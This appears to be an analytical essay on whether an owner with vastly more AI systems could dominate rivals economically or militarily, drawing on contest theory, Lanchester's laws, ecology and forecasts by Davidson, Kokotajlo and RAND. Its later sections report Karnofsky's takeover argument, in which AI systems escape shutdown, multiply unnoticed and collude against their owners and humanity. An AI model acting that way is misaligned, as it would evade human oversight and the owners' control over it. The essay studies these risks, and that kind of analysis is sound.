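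Forethought also considers whether a shortage of data could stop AI research from accelerating. AI systems learned today's methods from huge numbers of articles and programs written by people, but nobody will have written about the methods they invent next. They would also have to produce training data better than any human expert's. Forethought expects each problem to make every step of progress harder by about the same amount, so later steps would still take less time than earlier ones. It would be surprised if these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

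That conclusion depends on missing data delaying each step by the same percentage. If three steps would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so progress still accelerates. But if the delay grows from 50% to 100% and then to 167%, each step takes 18 months and progress doesn't accelerate. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant percentage delay, but no measurements.

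If data from the world is scarce, the number of systems matters less than where they work. A thousand systems in hospitals, factories and shops could learn things that a million in a closed data centre could not. A million systems spread across workplaces would be better still, because copies can pool what they learn and would encounter rare events, such as an unusual machine fault, far more often. Their owner would first have to persuade many customers to allow the systems into their workplaces.

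## How do numbers count when rivals compete for the same resource?

An extra system that adds almost nothing to the world's output can still be worth having if it takes something a rival would otherwise get. For example, if good news is about to raise a firm's share price, the first trading program to buy the shares makes the profit. A slightly faster program would take that profit instead, without changing the firm's value.

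### Too many boats

Economists usually explain this with fishing boats. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that the open sea yields no profit beyond the cost of fishing it, and that similar problems arise with oil, hunting and other resources that people own in common. Here are invented figures for a bay where a boat costs $20,000 a year to run and each added boat lowers every boat's catch by $1,000:

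| Boats | Catch per boat | Total catch | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $60,000 | $2.4 million | $1.6 million |
| 50 | $50,000 | $2.5 million | $1.5 million |
| 80 | $20,000 | $1.6 million | none |

The fiftieth boat lands $50,000 of fish but raises the total catch by only $1,000, because the other boats would have caught the rest. Beyond about fifty boats, each new one reduces the total. Captains keep arriving because each considers only what his own boat will catch. They stop at eighty boats, when the average catch just covers the cost of a boat.

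Real fisheries have gone a long way in this direction. The World Bank's *Giving Oceans a Break Could Generate US$83 Billion in Additional Benefits* (2017) estimated that less fishing would let stocks recover, so the world's boats would land more fish and their yearly profit would rise from $3 billion to $86 billion.

Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*, explains that two competing fishers are enough to cause the problem, and that a single owner who can keep others out solves it. Copies of an AI model usually share an owner, so they are more like a fleet than independent captains. Their owner can stop adding systems once an extra one would mostly take from the others. In the invented bay, a single owner would run 40 boats. Two rival owners who each maximised their own profit would run about 27 each, or about 53 in total. That is past the point where adding boats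 increases the total catch.

If many owners ran the same model, competition could leave them with no profit at all. Karpoff notes that competition does not destroy the whole value of the fishery when fishers differ in productivity, but owners of identical copies would not differ in this way.

### How much of the prize an advantage wins

In the bay, each owner's share of the catch equals its share of the boats. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed a more general formula for contests:

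share = E^m / (E^m + e^m)

Here E is one side's effort, e is the rival's, and m determines how strongly a difference in effort affects the result. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that the result can be either the share of a prize that the sides divide, such as customers, or the chance of winning a prize that only one side can have, such as a single contract.

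The table gives the larger side's share for three ratios of effort:

| Ratio of effort | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1 | 97% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
| 32 to 1 | 85% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 4.9 to 1 | 69% | 83% | 96% |

Any of these rows could describe a million systems facing a thousand. The top row applies if effort is proportional to the number of systems. If the contest depends on research, duplicated work could reduce the ratio to 32 to 1, or a shortage of computing power for experiments could reduce it to 4.9 to 1.

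When m is 1, diminishing returns that cut the larger side's advantage 200-fold reduce its share by only 17 percentage points. Because a share can't exceed 100%, the larger side's original advantage was far bigger than it needed for a large share. Showing that extra systems add little to output is therefore weak evidence that they add little to their owner's position.

The change is proportionally much bigger for the smaller side, whose share grows from 0.1% to 17%. It also matters to the larger side if that side has to win every time. With a 99.9% chance in each contest, the larger side wins ten in a row 99% of the time. With an 83% chance, it does so only 16% of the time, though it would almost always win a majority. A bid for a decisive strategic advantage might require winning every contest, if a single failure left the rival able to hit back.

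An added system is also worth far more to the side that has fewer. If one side has a million systems, the other has a thousand and m is 1, an added system takes about a millionth of the prize, whoever owns it. The larger side would take 99.9% of that share from its own other systems, while the smaller side would take 99.9% of it from its rival. For a prize of $10 billion a year, the added system would bring the smaller side about $10,000 a year and the larger side about $10.

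If each system costs $5,000 a year to run, the larger side would make more money by switching most of its systems off. With about 44,000 running, it would still win 98% of the prize. It would need the other systems only if the rival grew, or if it wanted the last 2% for reasons other than money. If both sides could run as many systems as they liked, each would end up with 500,000. They would split the prize equally and together spend half its value on the contest, much as in the fishing boat example.

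### Ratios and differences

Tullock's formula depends on the ratio of the two efforts. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative that depends on the difference between them:

share = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (E − e)))

The constant k determines how much a given difference in the number of systems affects the outcome. Suppose k is one millionth per system. A side with a million systems then wins a 73% share against a side with a thousand. If each side adds another million, the difference is unchanged, so the larger side still wins 73%. Under the ratio formula with m = 1, its share would drop from 99.9% to 67%.

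The smaller side keeps 27% with its thousand systems and would keep nearly as much with none. Under the ratio formula, by contrast, a side that commits nothing loses everything as long as the other commits something. Hirshleifer considered this a crucial flaw. If neither side made any effort, the tiniest effort by one would win the whole prize, so peace could never last. Surrender would never make sense either. But rivals do sometimes stay at peace or give in, and the difference formula allows for both.

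In war, Hirshleifer expects the ratio formula to fit when the battlefield is uniform, both sides have full information, and their weapons stay effective. He expects the difference formula to fit better when the losing side has refuges, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. Two owners whose systems bid in the same online auctions are closer to the ratio case. A company that keeps offline backups, or has machines its rival doesn't know about, is closer to the difference case because it can lose badly and still have something left.

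The ratio formula has the better theoretical support. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya group derivations of contest formulas into four types and report that the ratio formula can be derived in all four. But m has to be estimated from observation, and there are no observations yet of two owners competing for a prize with AI populations this large.

### Lanchester's laws

As m increases, the ratio formula approaches a contest that the stronger side always wins, however small its advantage. Hirshleifer notes that the equations of combat that the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916 are this extreme case. Lanchester wanted to know how far an army could make up for being outnumbered by having better soldiers.

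Lanchester's linear law describes a battle of duels, in which each soldier can fight only one enemy at a time. An army's strength is then its soldiers' ability multiplied by their number. His square law describes soldiers who can all aim at any enemy from a distance. A larger army then does more damage and also spreads the damage it receives over more soldiers, so its strength is its soldiers' ability multiplied by the square of their number.

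For a thousand systems to match a million, each would have to be a thousand times as able under the linear law and a million times as able under the square law. Ability here means how fast a system disables enemies, but being hard to disable helps just as much, so a system a thousand times better at both would meet the square law's requirement. If all the systems were equally able, the million would destroy the thousand and lose 1,000 systems under the linear law and about half of one under the square law.

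The square law assumes that all of the larger army can fight at once. If the million arrived as a thousand separate groups of a thousand, one after another, the smaller side would again need to be only a thousand times as able. Narrow ground can have a similar effect. In *Ant warfare*, Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023) staged battles in the video game Age of Empires II. On open ground, a small army of strong infantry could beat up to 50 weaker soldiers. When water barriers stopped the weaker soldiers from surrounding them, nine strong ones could beat up to 70.

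They then set 20 large Australian meat ants against up to 200 much smaller Argentine ants. Fewer meat ants died when the container floor had narrow wooden strips glued to it than when it was bare. This supports the idea that obstacles favour strength over numbers, but it does not show that either law gives the right exponent. For AI systems, a network with one well-guarded entrance would be like the narrow ground, and a million poorly protected devices like the open field.

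The laws have a mixed record in human battles. Iwo Jima in 1945 is weak evidence for any of them, because three very different laws all fit it well. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites a fit of 0.994 for the square law, where 1 would be perfect. The linear law scored 0.903, and a logarithmic law, in which the enemy's numbers don't affect a side's losses, scored 0.941.

Lanchester's laws fit other battles less well. In *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004), Lucas and Turkes found that none of the three laws matched the daily data particularly well or was consistently better than the others. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) had already concluded that neither the linear nor the square law fitted the Ardennes.

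In *Model Selection in Historical Research Using Approximate Bayesian Computation*, Rubio-Campillo (2016) tested four versions of Lanchester's laws on more than a thousand battles fought between 1620 and 1905. He ran a million simulations per version in each of four periods and examined the 500 runs that came closest to the recorded casualties. None of these used the linear or the square law. The logarithmic law with an allowance for soldiers' fatigue performed best.

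If the logarithmic law held when a million fighters faced a thousand equally able ones, both sides would lose the same percentage of their fighters, so each fighter on the smaller side would disable a million times as many enemies as each fighter on the larger side. That is hard to believe. The records can't show whether the law holds at such odds, because commanders who are so heavily outnumbered seldom fight.

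Numbers seem to have become more important in battle over time. Rubio-Campillo estimated that a soldier on the side with proportionally lighter losses was worth 2.4 enemy soldiers in the seventeenth century, but only 1.6 after 1861. He suggests that standard training and mass-produced weapons made soldiers more alike. Copies of one AI model are more alike than any soldiers, so if both sides had the same model, they would differ mainly in numbers and equipment.

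A large force also has to act together. *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* reviews fights between groups of animals and finds that the larger group usually wins. Vervet monkeys were one exception. Their larger groups were more spread out, and spread-out groups were less likely to win. Being spread out matters less for AI systems that communicate over a network, though they have other difficulties coordinating.

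Lanchester's laws also treat a disabled fighter as permanently lost, but an AI system that an attacker shuts down can start again from its saved weights on any free machine. Shutting down a rival's systems one at a time would therefore achieve little while the rival's hardware survived.

### Which species takes over

Animals and plants also compete without fighting, by using up what others need. Two species that depend on the same scarce resource cannot both survive indefinitely at steady numbers, a result ecologists call competitive exclusion. The ecologist David Tilman proposed that the winner is the species whose population can hold steady on the least of the resource.

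Suppose one kind of algae needs at least five units of phosphorus in the water to maintain its numbers, and another needs three. While there are more than three units, the second kind keeps multiplying and using up phosphorus. Once the level falls below five, the first kind begins to die out.

In a market for AI work, the pay for a job could be the equivalent of the phosphorus. As owners add systems, they compete for the same jobs and the pay falls. Suppose a weak system costs $1 an hour to run and does one job an hour, while a strong one costs $1,000 an hour and does 500. The weak system breaks even at $1 a job and the strong one at $2, so once pay falls below $2, the strong one loses money and the weak ones take over. If the strong system could do 2,000 jobs an hour, it would break even at 50 cents and displace the weak ones. Tilman's rule therefore favours the system with the lowest cost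 per job, which may not be the one with the lowest cost per hour.

Under this rule, an early lead in numbers doesn't affect who wins in the end. If the smaller side's systems were slightly cheaper per job and their number grew 1% a week faster, that side would overtake a rival a thousand times its size in about thirteen years. If both sides ran the same model at the same cost, neither would displace the other and the ratio would stay at a thousand to one. Two different models could also both survive if different resources limited them, for example if one used less electricity and the other less memory.

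Experiments mostly support Tilman's rule. A 2005 review counted eight experimental papers for it and five against, but *Is There Really Insufficient Support for Tilman's R\* Concept?* (2007) re-examined the same thirteen and counted twelve in favour. In reply, *Evaluating support for the resource-ratio hypothesis* agreed that most of the well-conducted tests support the wider theory, but added that such tests are few and that most studied freshwater algae and similar organisms in laboratories or small artificial ecosystems.

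Algae multiply whenever they have enough food, but an owner decides how many AI systems to run, and this difference matters more than the number of tests. Even agents that start their own helpers need computing power that the owner has made available. The owner could leave profitable work undone to keep its chips for research. It could also run systems at a loss for years until a rival with less money gave up, and so win even if its systems cost more per job.

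### Many simple thieves against one clever one

Calcagni's coin-stealing game sets many simple AIs against one advanced AI, and adding running costs makes it easier to judge. Suppose a simple AI costs s per round and steals p coins on average, while the advanced AI costs t and steals Cq. Each stolen coin then costs s/p for the simple AIs and t/(Cq) for the advanced one. With equal budgets, the side with the lower cost per coin steals more. The comparison doesn't depend on the number of AIs, and the result is much like Tilman's rule.

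Two sides with the same average can also face different risks. Suppose 1,000 simple AIs each have a 10% chance of taking one coin per round, and the advanced AI has a 10% chance of taking 1,000. Both sides average 100 coins per round, but the simple AIs take between 80 and 120 in almost every round, while the advanced AI usually takes nothing. If each side starts with 1,000 coins, the advanced AI has a 10% chance of taking all the other side's coins in the first round, while the simple AIs have almost no chance of doing so.

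Calcagni noticed this too, and suggested that a few advanced AIs suit a sudden strike and many simple ones suit a long guerrilla campaign. His suggestion depends on his assumption that the simple AIs succeed or fail independently. But copies of one model share weaknesses, so a single good defence might stop them all in the same round and end their steady income.

The formula also doesn't cap theft at what the rival has. A million simple AIs would take about 100,000 coins per round, even from a rival with only 5,000. It also ignores defence, because the chance of success is the same whether one system or a million guard the coins. Calcagni's fuller version of the game includes resources that are harder to steal, as well as ability ratings, but he did not work out who would win it. He also assumed that neither side could keep secrets. If they could, he expected advanced AIs to do better because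 they could set elaborate traps, though many simple AIs would still be useful as scouts.

In his account, a sudden strike works because the victim no longer has the resources to run its systems. AI systems are similarly vulnerable through their hardware. A million of them might run in one rented data centre, where the landlord, a government or a power failure could stop them all at once. A thousand would need at most a few racks, and their owner could keep spare racks elsewhere. Suppose each site has a 10% chance of being cut off during a conflict, independently of the others. The side with a million systems in one data centre then has a 10% chance of losing them all, while a side that can run its thousand at any of three sites has a 0.1% chance of being left with none.

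## Could the side with more systems outgrow its rivals?

The formulas for contests assume that each side's size is fixed. But over several years, an owner can spend its systems' earnings on chips, power stations and factories, and so run more systems. If the larger side grows faster as a result, it could end up with almost the whole world economy without attacking anyone. If both sides grow at the same rate, the larger one stays ahead by the same ratio.

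### When a lead widens by itself

Suppose two economies produce 60 and 40 units a year, and both grow by 5% a year. After sixteen years they produce 131 and 87, so the larger still has 60% of the total. Exponential growth, meaning growth at a constant percentage, leaves relative sizes unchanged when both economies grow at the same rate.

The result is different if growth speeds up with size. In an August 2025 essay for Forethought on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Tom Davidson illustrates this with the formula:

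Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is output at the start, t is the number of years, and k sets the pace. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output. If k is 0.001, the larger economy starts by growing 6% a year and the smaller one 4%:

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
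| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The formula breaks down before the end of year 17, because it makes the larger economy's output infinite by then. Until that point, the smaller economy follows the same path eight years and four months later. That delay matters little while growth is slow, but a great deal once output doubles every few months. If both economies eventually reach the same physical limit, the lead disappears when the smaller one gets there, eight years and four months after the larger.

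### What a country would need to outgrow the world

Davidson calls his essay speculative. Its main premise is that growth could accelerate once AI systems and robots do all the work, because more output would buy more labour, which would produce more output. He notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much. For one country to end up with nearly everything, output would eventually have to double every couple of years.

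Trade complicates the argument, because countries that trade freely grow as a bloc. The United States has about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading and everyone else had the same technology, the countries with the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest without trading with them. Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar gain would take the United States to about 70%. A 25% share can't grow eightfold, but American output could grow eightfold relative to everyone else's. The United States and its allies together already have more than half of world output.

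However, no country is self-sufficient. Chip production depends on specialised firms in several countries, such as the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and could recover quickly if growth was fast. It might also stop trading gradually, or threaten to stop in order to negotiate better terms.

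Equal loss is a generous assumption. If a country with 55% of world output lost two thirds of its own output while the rest of the world lost half, its share would fall to 45%, and it could no longer outgrow the others.

Davidson takes copying more seriously than either of these problems. Countries behind the frontier can imitate technologies that the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly with training techniques that American companies had developed. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, with a graph of how performance rose with computing power, helped others to reproduce the model. Anyone who buys a robot can also take it apart to learn how it works.

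The leader's companies would also want to do business abroad, because they would have abundant AI labour but most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries. For example, American AI systems might direct workers in German factories to build the first self-replicating robots, which would then build the next generation in Germany too. If several American companies competed for this business, German firms might keep most of the profit.

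A government could forbid such sales, but this would lower national income. Davidson thinks a ban would take a large, co-ordinated effort that a democracy would probably find unappealing. He thinks a ban is more likely if an alliance wants to outgrow authoritarian countries, or if a small group has seized power and uses obedient AI systems to run the state.

Members of such an alliance might worry about being outgrown next. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this fear would stop them, because a shared ideology or a binding agreement could hold the alliance together. A single country's government could prevent part of its economy from breaking away.

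A country could also outgrow its rivals by capturing solar energy in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have vastly more resources than its rivals. If a country with 60% of world output captured 60% of that energy, its share of output would not rise, but its temporary lead could become permanent because rivals could no longer catch up just by reaching the same level of technology. Its share would rise only if early arrivals could keep others out, which Davidson thinks is possible but uncertain.

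He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it tried hard to stop others from copying its technology.

### Can rivals copy fast enough?

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, thinks copying would be a much smaller obstacle because leaks, spying and imitation happen at human speed. If the leader's technology advanced a hundred times as fast as normal, engineers elsewhere would still need months to reverse-engineer a new product, which would be obsolete by then. Spying would also become harder once AI systems, rather than people, held the secrets.

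Davidson replied that the rivals would have AI too. Someone who copies a product starts with clues that its inventor lacked, so AI should speed up copying about as much as it speeds up invention. Kokotajlo largely agreed if the rivals had equally good AI, but he was thinking of rivals six months behind during an intelligence explosion. Davidson estimated that in a scenario like *AI 2027*, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each much more able and thinking four times as fast. He accepted that copying could well be too slow with a gap that large.

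They still disagreed about what would happen afterwards. Davidson expected software progress to level off, after which rivals would have AI about as good as the leader's and perhaps years to catch up while everyone built robots and factories. Kokotajlo expected the leader to control more than half of the most useful industry by then. The disagreement depends on how fast factories and robots could multiply. Davidson agreed that the leader would win if it controlled more than half of that industry within six months, but was unsure whether physical capital could double in under three months so early.

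Kokotajlo had previously explained, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, that his own case for a runaway leader confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If rivals discover ten ideas a year, thirty secret ideas put the leader three years ahead. If everyone works ten times as fast, the same ideas put it less than four months ahead. Faster progress may shorten the lead needed for a decisive advantage, but acceleration alone doesn't bring the leader any closer to that advantage.

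Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to two cars accelerating onto a motorway. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays the same number of seconds behind, like the smaller economy in the table. If most of the ideas both projects use are public, the lead in time shrinks. He therefore thinks it matters how much of the world's relevant research the leader does itself, and guesses that 30% at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough.

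Today's leading AI companies are months ahead of their rivals. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that a US government testing centre put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The German broadcaster DW puts China's earlier lag at up to five years. Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the frontier by an average of four months in 2026.

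A lead of the same length gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. If the computing power needed to run an AI of a given ability falls 13-fold a year, as recent prices roughly suggest, a seven-month lead lets a developer run about 4.5 times as many equally able systems as a rival with the same chips. If efficiency improved three times as fast and the lead stayed at seven months, the developer could run about 90 times as many as the rival.

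The length of the delay also depends on what the leader sells and how well it protects the rest. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, researchers and data from what they get from the United States. The second category includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). In *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, Seth (2026) reports that Anthropic has blamed unauthorised distillation for how quickly Chinese rivals are closing the gap.

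A rival can use distillation to follow the leader closely but not to overtake it, because once the rival catches up, it has no better model to copy. If the leader stopped selling access, the rival would have to rely on its own research, but the leader would lose the income from those sales. So far, the expected effect of restrictions is modest. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind, two months more than the average since 2023.

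### RAND's model of economic dominance

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), published by RAND, models mathematically whether the gaps between a leading and a following bloc widen or close. The model tracks gaps in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, the hardware available to run it and, in some versions, other capital. Together these determine the gap in income.

The simplest version has plenty of hardware, and investment responds at once when a bloc becomes more productive. With simplified letters, and once the leader's initial head start is over, it becomes:

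yearly change in T = b × D − a × T

yearly change in D = d × T − c × D

T is the technology gap between the blocs, and D is the deployment gap, or the difference in how widely they use AI. Both are logarithms of ratios, so zero means the blocs are equal. Imitation narrows the technology gap at rate a, and the follower's own adoption of AI narrows the deployment gap at rate c. But wider use gives the leader experience that improves its technology at rate b, and better technology encourages wider use at rate d. If b × d is greater than a × c, the gaps keep widening.

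Suppose a and c are both 0.2, and the leader starts 1.5 times ahead in both technology and deployment. If b and d are 0.1, its lead in each shrinks to about 1.06 times after twenty years. If b and d are 0.3, each lead grows to about 20 times over the same period, even though rivals copy just as quickly in both cases.

Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. It weakens when the leader runs short of hardware, since the leader can't use more AI than its chips allow. A slower loop can then take over: the leader spends its higher income on hardware, which lets it use more AI, learn more and earn still more. The shortage protects the leader if it can afford to build its way out faster than the follower can. These two conditions, together with the speed of investment, give the model's four cases:

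| | Plenty of hardware | Too little hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Investment responds quickly | Gaps widen if technology and deployment reinforce each other faster than the follower catches up | Gaps widen if income buys hardware, and hardware improves technology, faster than the follower catches up |
| Investment responds slowly | The same condition applies, but income gaps take longer to appear | Gaps widen if the delayed effects of income, hardware and capital reinforce one another strongly enough |

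A third loop, an intelligence explosion, makes the rate a negative in the equations, so the technology gap widens by itself.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, and gave the leader a head start of three months to two years. The blocs converged in about 21% of runs. In about 51%, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years, which requires it to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. In the other 28%, the blocs were diverging, but after twenty years the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

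A longer head start hardly changed how many runs diverged, but it made the gaps larger. When investment responded quickly, the share that reached a hundredfold gap was 46% with a three-month head start and 62% with a two-year one.

These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew the technology gap's effect on its own growth evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and any value above zero makes the model diverge. That choice alone made about five eighths of the runs, roughly 2,500, diverge. Of these, 1,942 reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, which had no intelligence explosion, only 82 did, or about 5%. Reinvestment in hardware caused 80 of those 82, and the development flywheel caused the other two.

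The upper limit of 0.50 is based on estimates of how much automated research could speed up software, and assumes that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after rivals have copied what they can. If the leader kept only a twentieth, the same calculation would give about 0.1, and the gap would widen much more slowly. Sytsma also notes that if the follower caught up faster as the gap grew, the gap would tend to settle at a very large but finite size.

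The follower can try to slow the leader down. Sytsma took the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap and changed the model's values from the moment the leader became five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supplies, while "ecosystem containment" limits the use of its AI in other countries. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20:

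| Policy | Strength | Without an intelligence explosion | With an intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 30.1% | 3.0% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 67.5% | 6.2% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 92.8% | 11.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 14.5% | 0.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 19.3% | 0.8% |

Acting earlier helped most during an intelligence explosion. In those runs, strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap about 25% of the time if the follower acted while the leader was only slightly richer. Sytsma concludes that the timing of a policy may matter more than its strength. This conclusion fits the explosive runs better than the non-explosive ones, where strong denial worked three times as often as weak denial applied at the same point.

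Sytsma does not explain how a bloc with a fifth of the leader's income could cut off the leader's chips. The bloc would need to control something the leader could not easily replace, such as the machines that make chips.

### When the extra systems run short of something else

The RAND model assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour. In the model, total labour is the number of people plus the number of AI systems, adjusted for each system's productivity. A shortage of people therefore never makes extra systems less useful, and other capital can grow along with them. These assumptions exclude the weak links that could leave most of a million systems with little valuable work.

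In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes the assumption and concludes that dominance remains possible. If the elasticity of substitution between people and AI is above one, extra AI adds less while people still do much of the work, but the model behaves almost as before once AI does most of it. If the elasticity is below one, the same formula gives the opposite result, because people become the bottleneck.

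The table applies the appendix's formula to two sides with 1,000 workers each, assuming AI systems are as productive as people. Only the last column can be compared between rows.

| Elasticity | Effective labour with 1,000 systems | Effective labour with 1,000,000 systems | Larger side's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 2,000 | 1,001,000 | 500 times |
| 2 | 4,000 | 1,064,000 | 266 times |
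| 0.5 | 500 | 999 | 2 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the smaller side could nearly catch up without spending more. If running costs keep falling 13-fold a year, it could afford 10,000 systems in about eleven months. That is a hundredth of its rival's number, but it would give the smaller side 91% of its rival's effective labour. The larger side would gain almost nothing from the same fall in costs, because it already has more systems than its workers can support.

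But the larger side could also buy more of whatever is scarce. In this example, one more worker adds about four times as much to its effective labour as to the smaller side's, so it can afford to pay much more. If it hired away half of the smaller side's workers, its advantage would grow from 2 to 4.5 times. This opportunity might not last, because once the smaller side had 10,000 systems, an extra worker would be worth only 1.2 times as much to the larger side as to the smaller.

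The scarce input could equally be factories, minerals or chip-making machines, and its owners might keep much of the gain. Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed about this in the case of ASML, which makes chip-making machines. Davidson thought ASML could demand a large share of the profits because it could wait six months and deal with the second-best AI developer. Kokotajlo expected superhuman systems to get around this, for example by paying ASML's suppliers to work for the leading developer or by taking over the company.

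To outgrow the world, a single AI company would have to acquire vast amounts of scarce inputs. Davidson thinks it would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital. Since the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, a company that started with $1 trillion would have to double its capital nine times to overtake the rest of the world. If it expected to keep its monopoly for nine months, it would have to double its capital every month.

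Davidson originally estimated that, soon after AI matched human abilities, capital would double in about a year. At that rate, nine doublings would take about nine years. He later thought the company's chances were better, because a software intelligence explosion would already have given it much stronger AI. Even so, governments would have years, or at least months, to notice the new factories, and strong national security reasons to intervene.

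## Could the side with more systems overpower its rivals?

An owner that could not outgrow its rivals might still try to defeat them by force. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems no more capable than people could defeat all of humanity if enough of them worked together.

### Defeat by numbers alone

Karnofsky estimates that the computers used to train the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it. He assumed that training would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations and that each copy would need 10^14 per second, so the computation used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year. They would outnumber the active and reserve members of the American armed forces by more than a hundred to one and equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

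Karnofsky expected people to start most of these copies themselves, because the work would be profitable. The copies would earn money that could buy more computers, and they would find ways to run more copies on the same hardware. If they turned against people, they would first need a place to run where nobody could switch them off. He thought they could get this with the help of human allies, and could then build up enough military equipment to win.

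The argument assumes, as Karnofsky said openly, that the systems all try to overthrow humanity and act together. He left aside why they would want to. Some people object that many companies and governments would have AI and would keep one another in check. He replied that this would not help if the AI systems on every side joined forces. When a reader asked why systems with even slightly different goals would co-operate, Karnofsky said there was no clear answer, but he thought co-operation reasonably likely if developers built them all in much the same way.

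The conclusion that AI systems could take over depends less on their huge number than it seems to. One critic doubted that anyone would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers arriving within about a year, or could use so many outside a few sectors, but still found a takeover plausible because it did not require that many. Karnofsky's second scenario supports this. In it, people run only a few human-level systems and use most of the world's computers for other things. A single escaped system could then make a few copies of itself, earn money and multiply. The starting number hardly matters because the danger comes from the system's ability to grow unnoticed.

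The argument from numbers alone is much weaker for a side with a million systems. That is one system for every 5,000 people of working age, so the side would have to rely on its systems' speed and ability.

### When the defenders have AI too

In Karnofsky's scenario, all the AI systems are on one side and people are on the other. If two rival owners both have obedient systems, the balance of power that he dismissed could matter a great deal. Even a side with only a thousand superhuman systems could use them to watch for intrusions, repair its software and plan its defence. It would not have to match its rival's output if it could make an attack fail or leave the attacker worse off.

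The smaller side could also look for allies, since the other owners have a reason to pool their systems against one that seems about to dominate everyone. If 200 owners with a thousand systems each formed an alliance, the larger side would have five times as many systems as its opponents, instead of a thousand times as many.

But it is a large assumption that the systems would obey their owners. If both sides ran copies of the same model, and those copies put their shared aims above their owners' orders, the owner with a million copies would be no safer than the owner with a thousand.

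Even enormous superiority does not guarantee control. Mateusz gives the example of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have violently resisted every attempt to establish contact. Any modern state could destroy them, but none has found a morally acceptable way to change how they live. The example is weaker evidence about a rival that the stronger side badly wanted to subdue, because nobody has much to gain from controlling the island.

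### From thinking to fighting

AI systems in a data centre can design a weapon, but someone has to manufacture it and bring it into service. According to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, armed forces take years to absorb AI technology, so a lead of a few months over Chinese models has almost no military value. It cites no study for this, but Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the publication that adoption is slow because battlefield AI needs clean data, secure places to run, clear rules about who may authorise what, and connections to equipment that wasn't designed to work with it. He thinks most programmes get stuck between a prototype and something that troops can trust.

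Another obstacle is that most military AI works only while connected to the internet, and in a war the enemy would soon try to cut the connection. If it succeeded, a million systems in a distant data centre would be of no use to a ship with room for only enough hardware to run two.

Delays also give rivals time to copy. Writing for the Modern War Institute, the US Army researcher Kyle Dotterrer contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for most of a century, yet only nine countries have ever built a bomb, because enriched uranium is so hard to obtain. AI chips, by contrast, are sold around the world, and ideas in AI spread within weeks or months. Dotterrer concludes that the advantage goes to whoever puts new capabilities into service fastest, which takes computing power, skilled engineers and an organisation that can adapt.

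The side with a million systems would have plenty of computing power, and its systems could do much of the engineering. They would do less to speed up an organisation that insists on testing equipment before trusting it. However, Dotterrer's evidence comes from technology that companies publish or sell, and an owner that kept its best systems secret would lose its lead more slowly. A force made up mostly of machines would also have fewer people to retrain. Several years is therefore a reasonable guess for today's armed forces, but it may be too long for a side willing to replace them with machines.

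### Could a few breakthroughs be enough?

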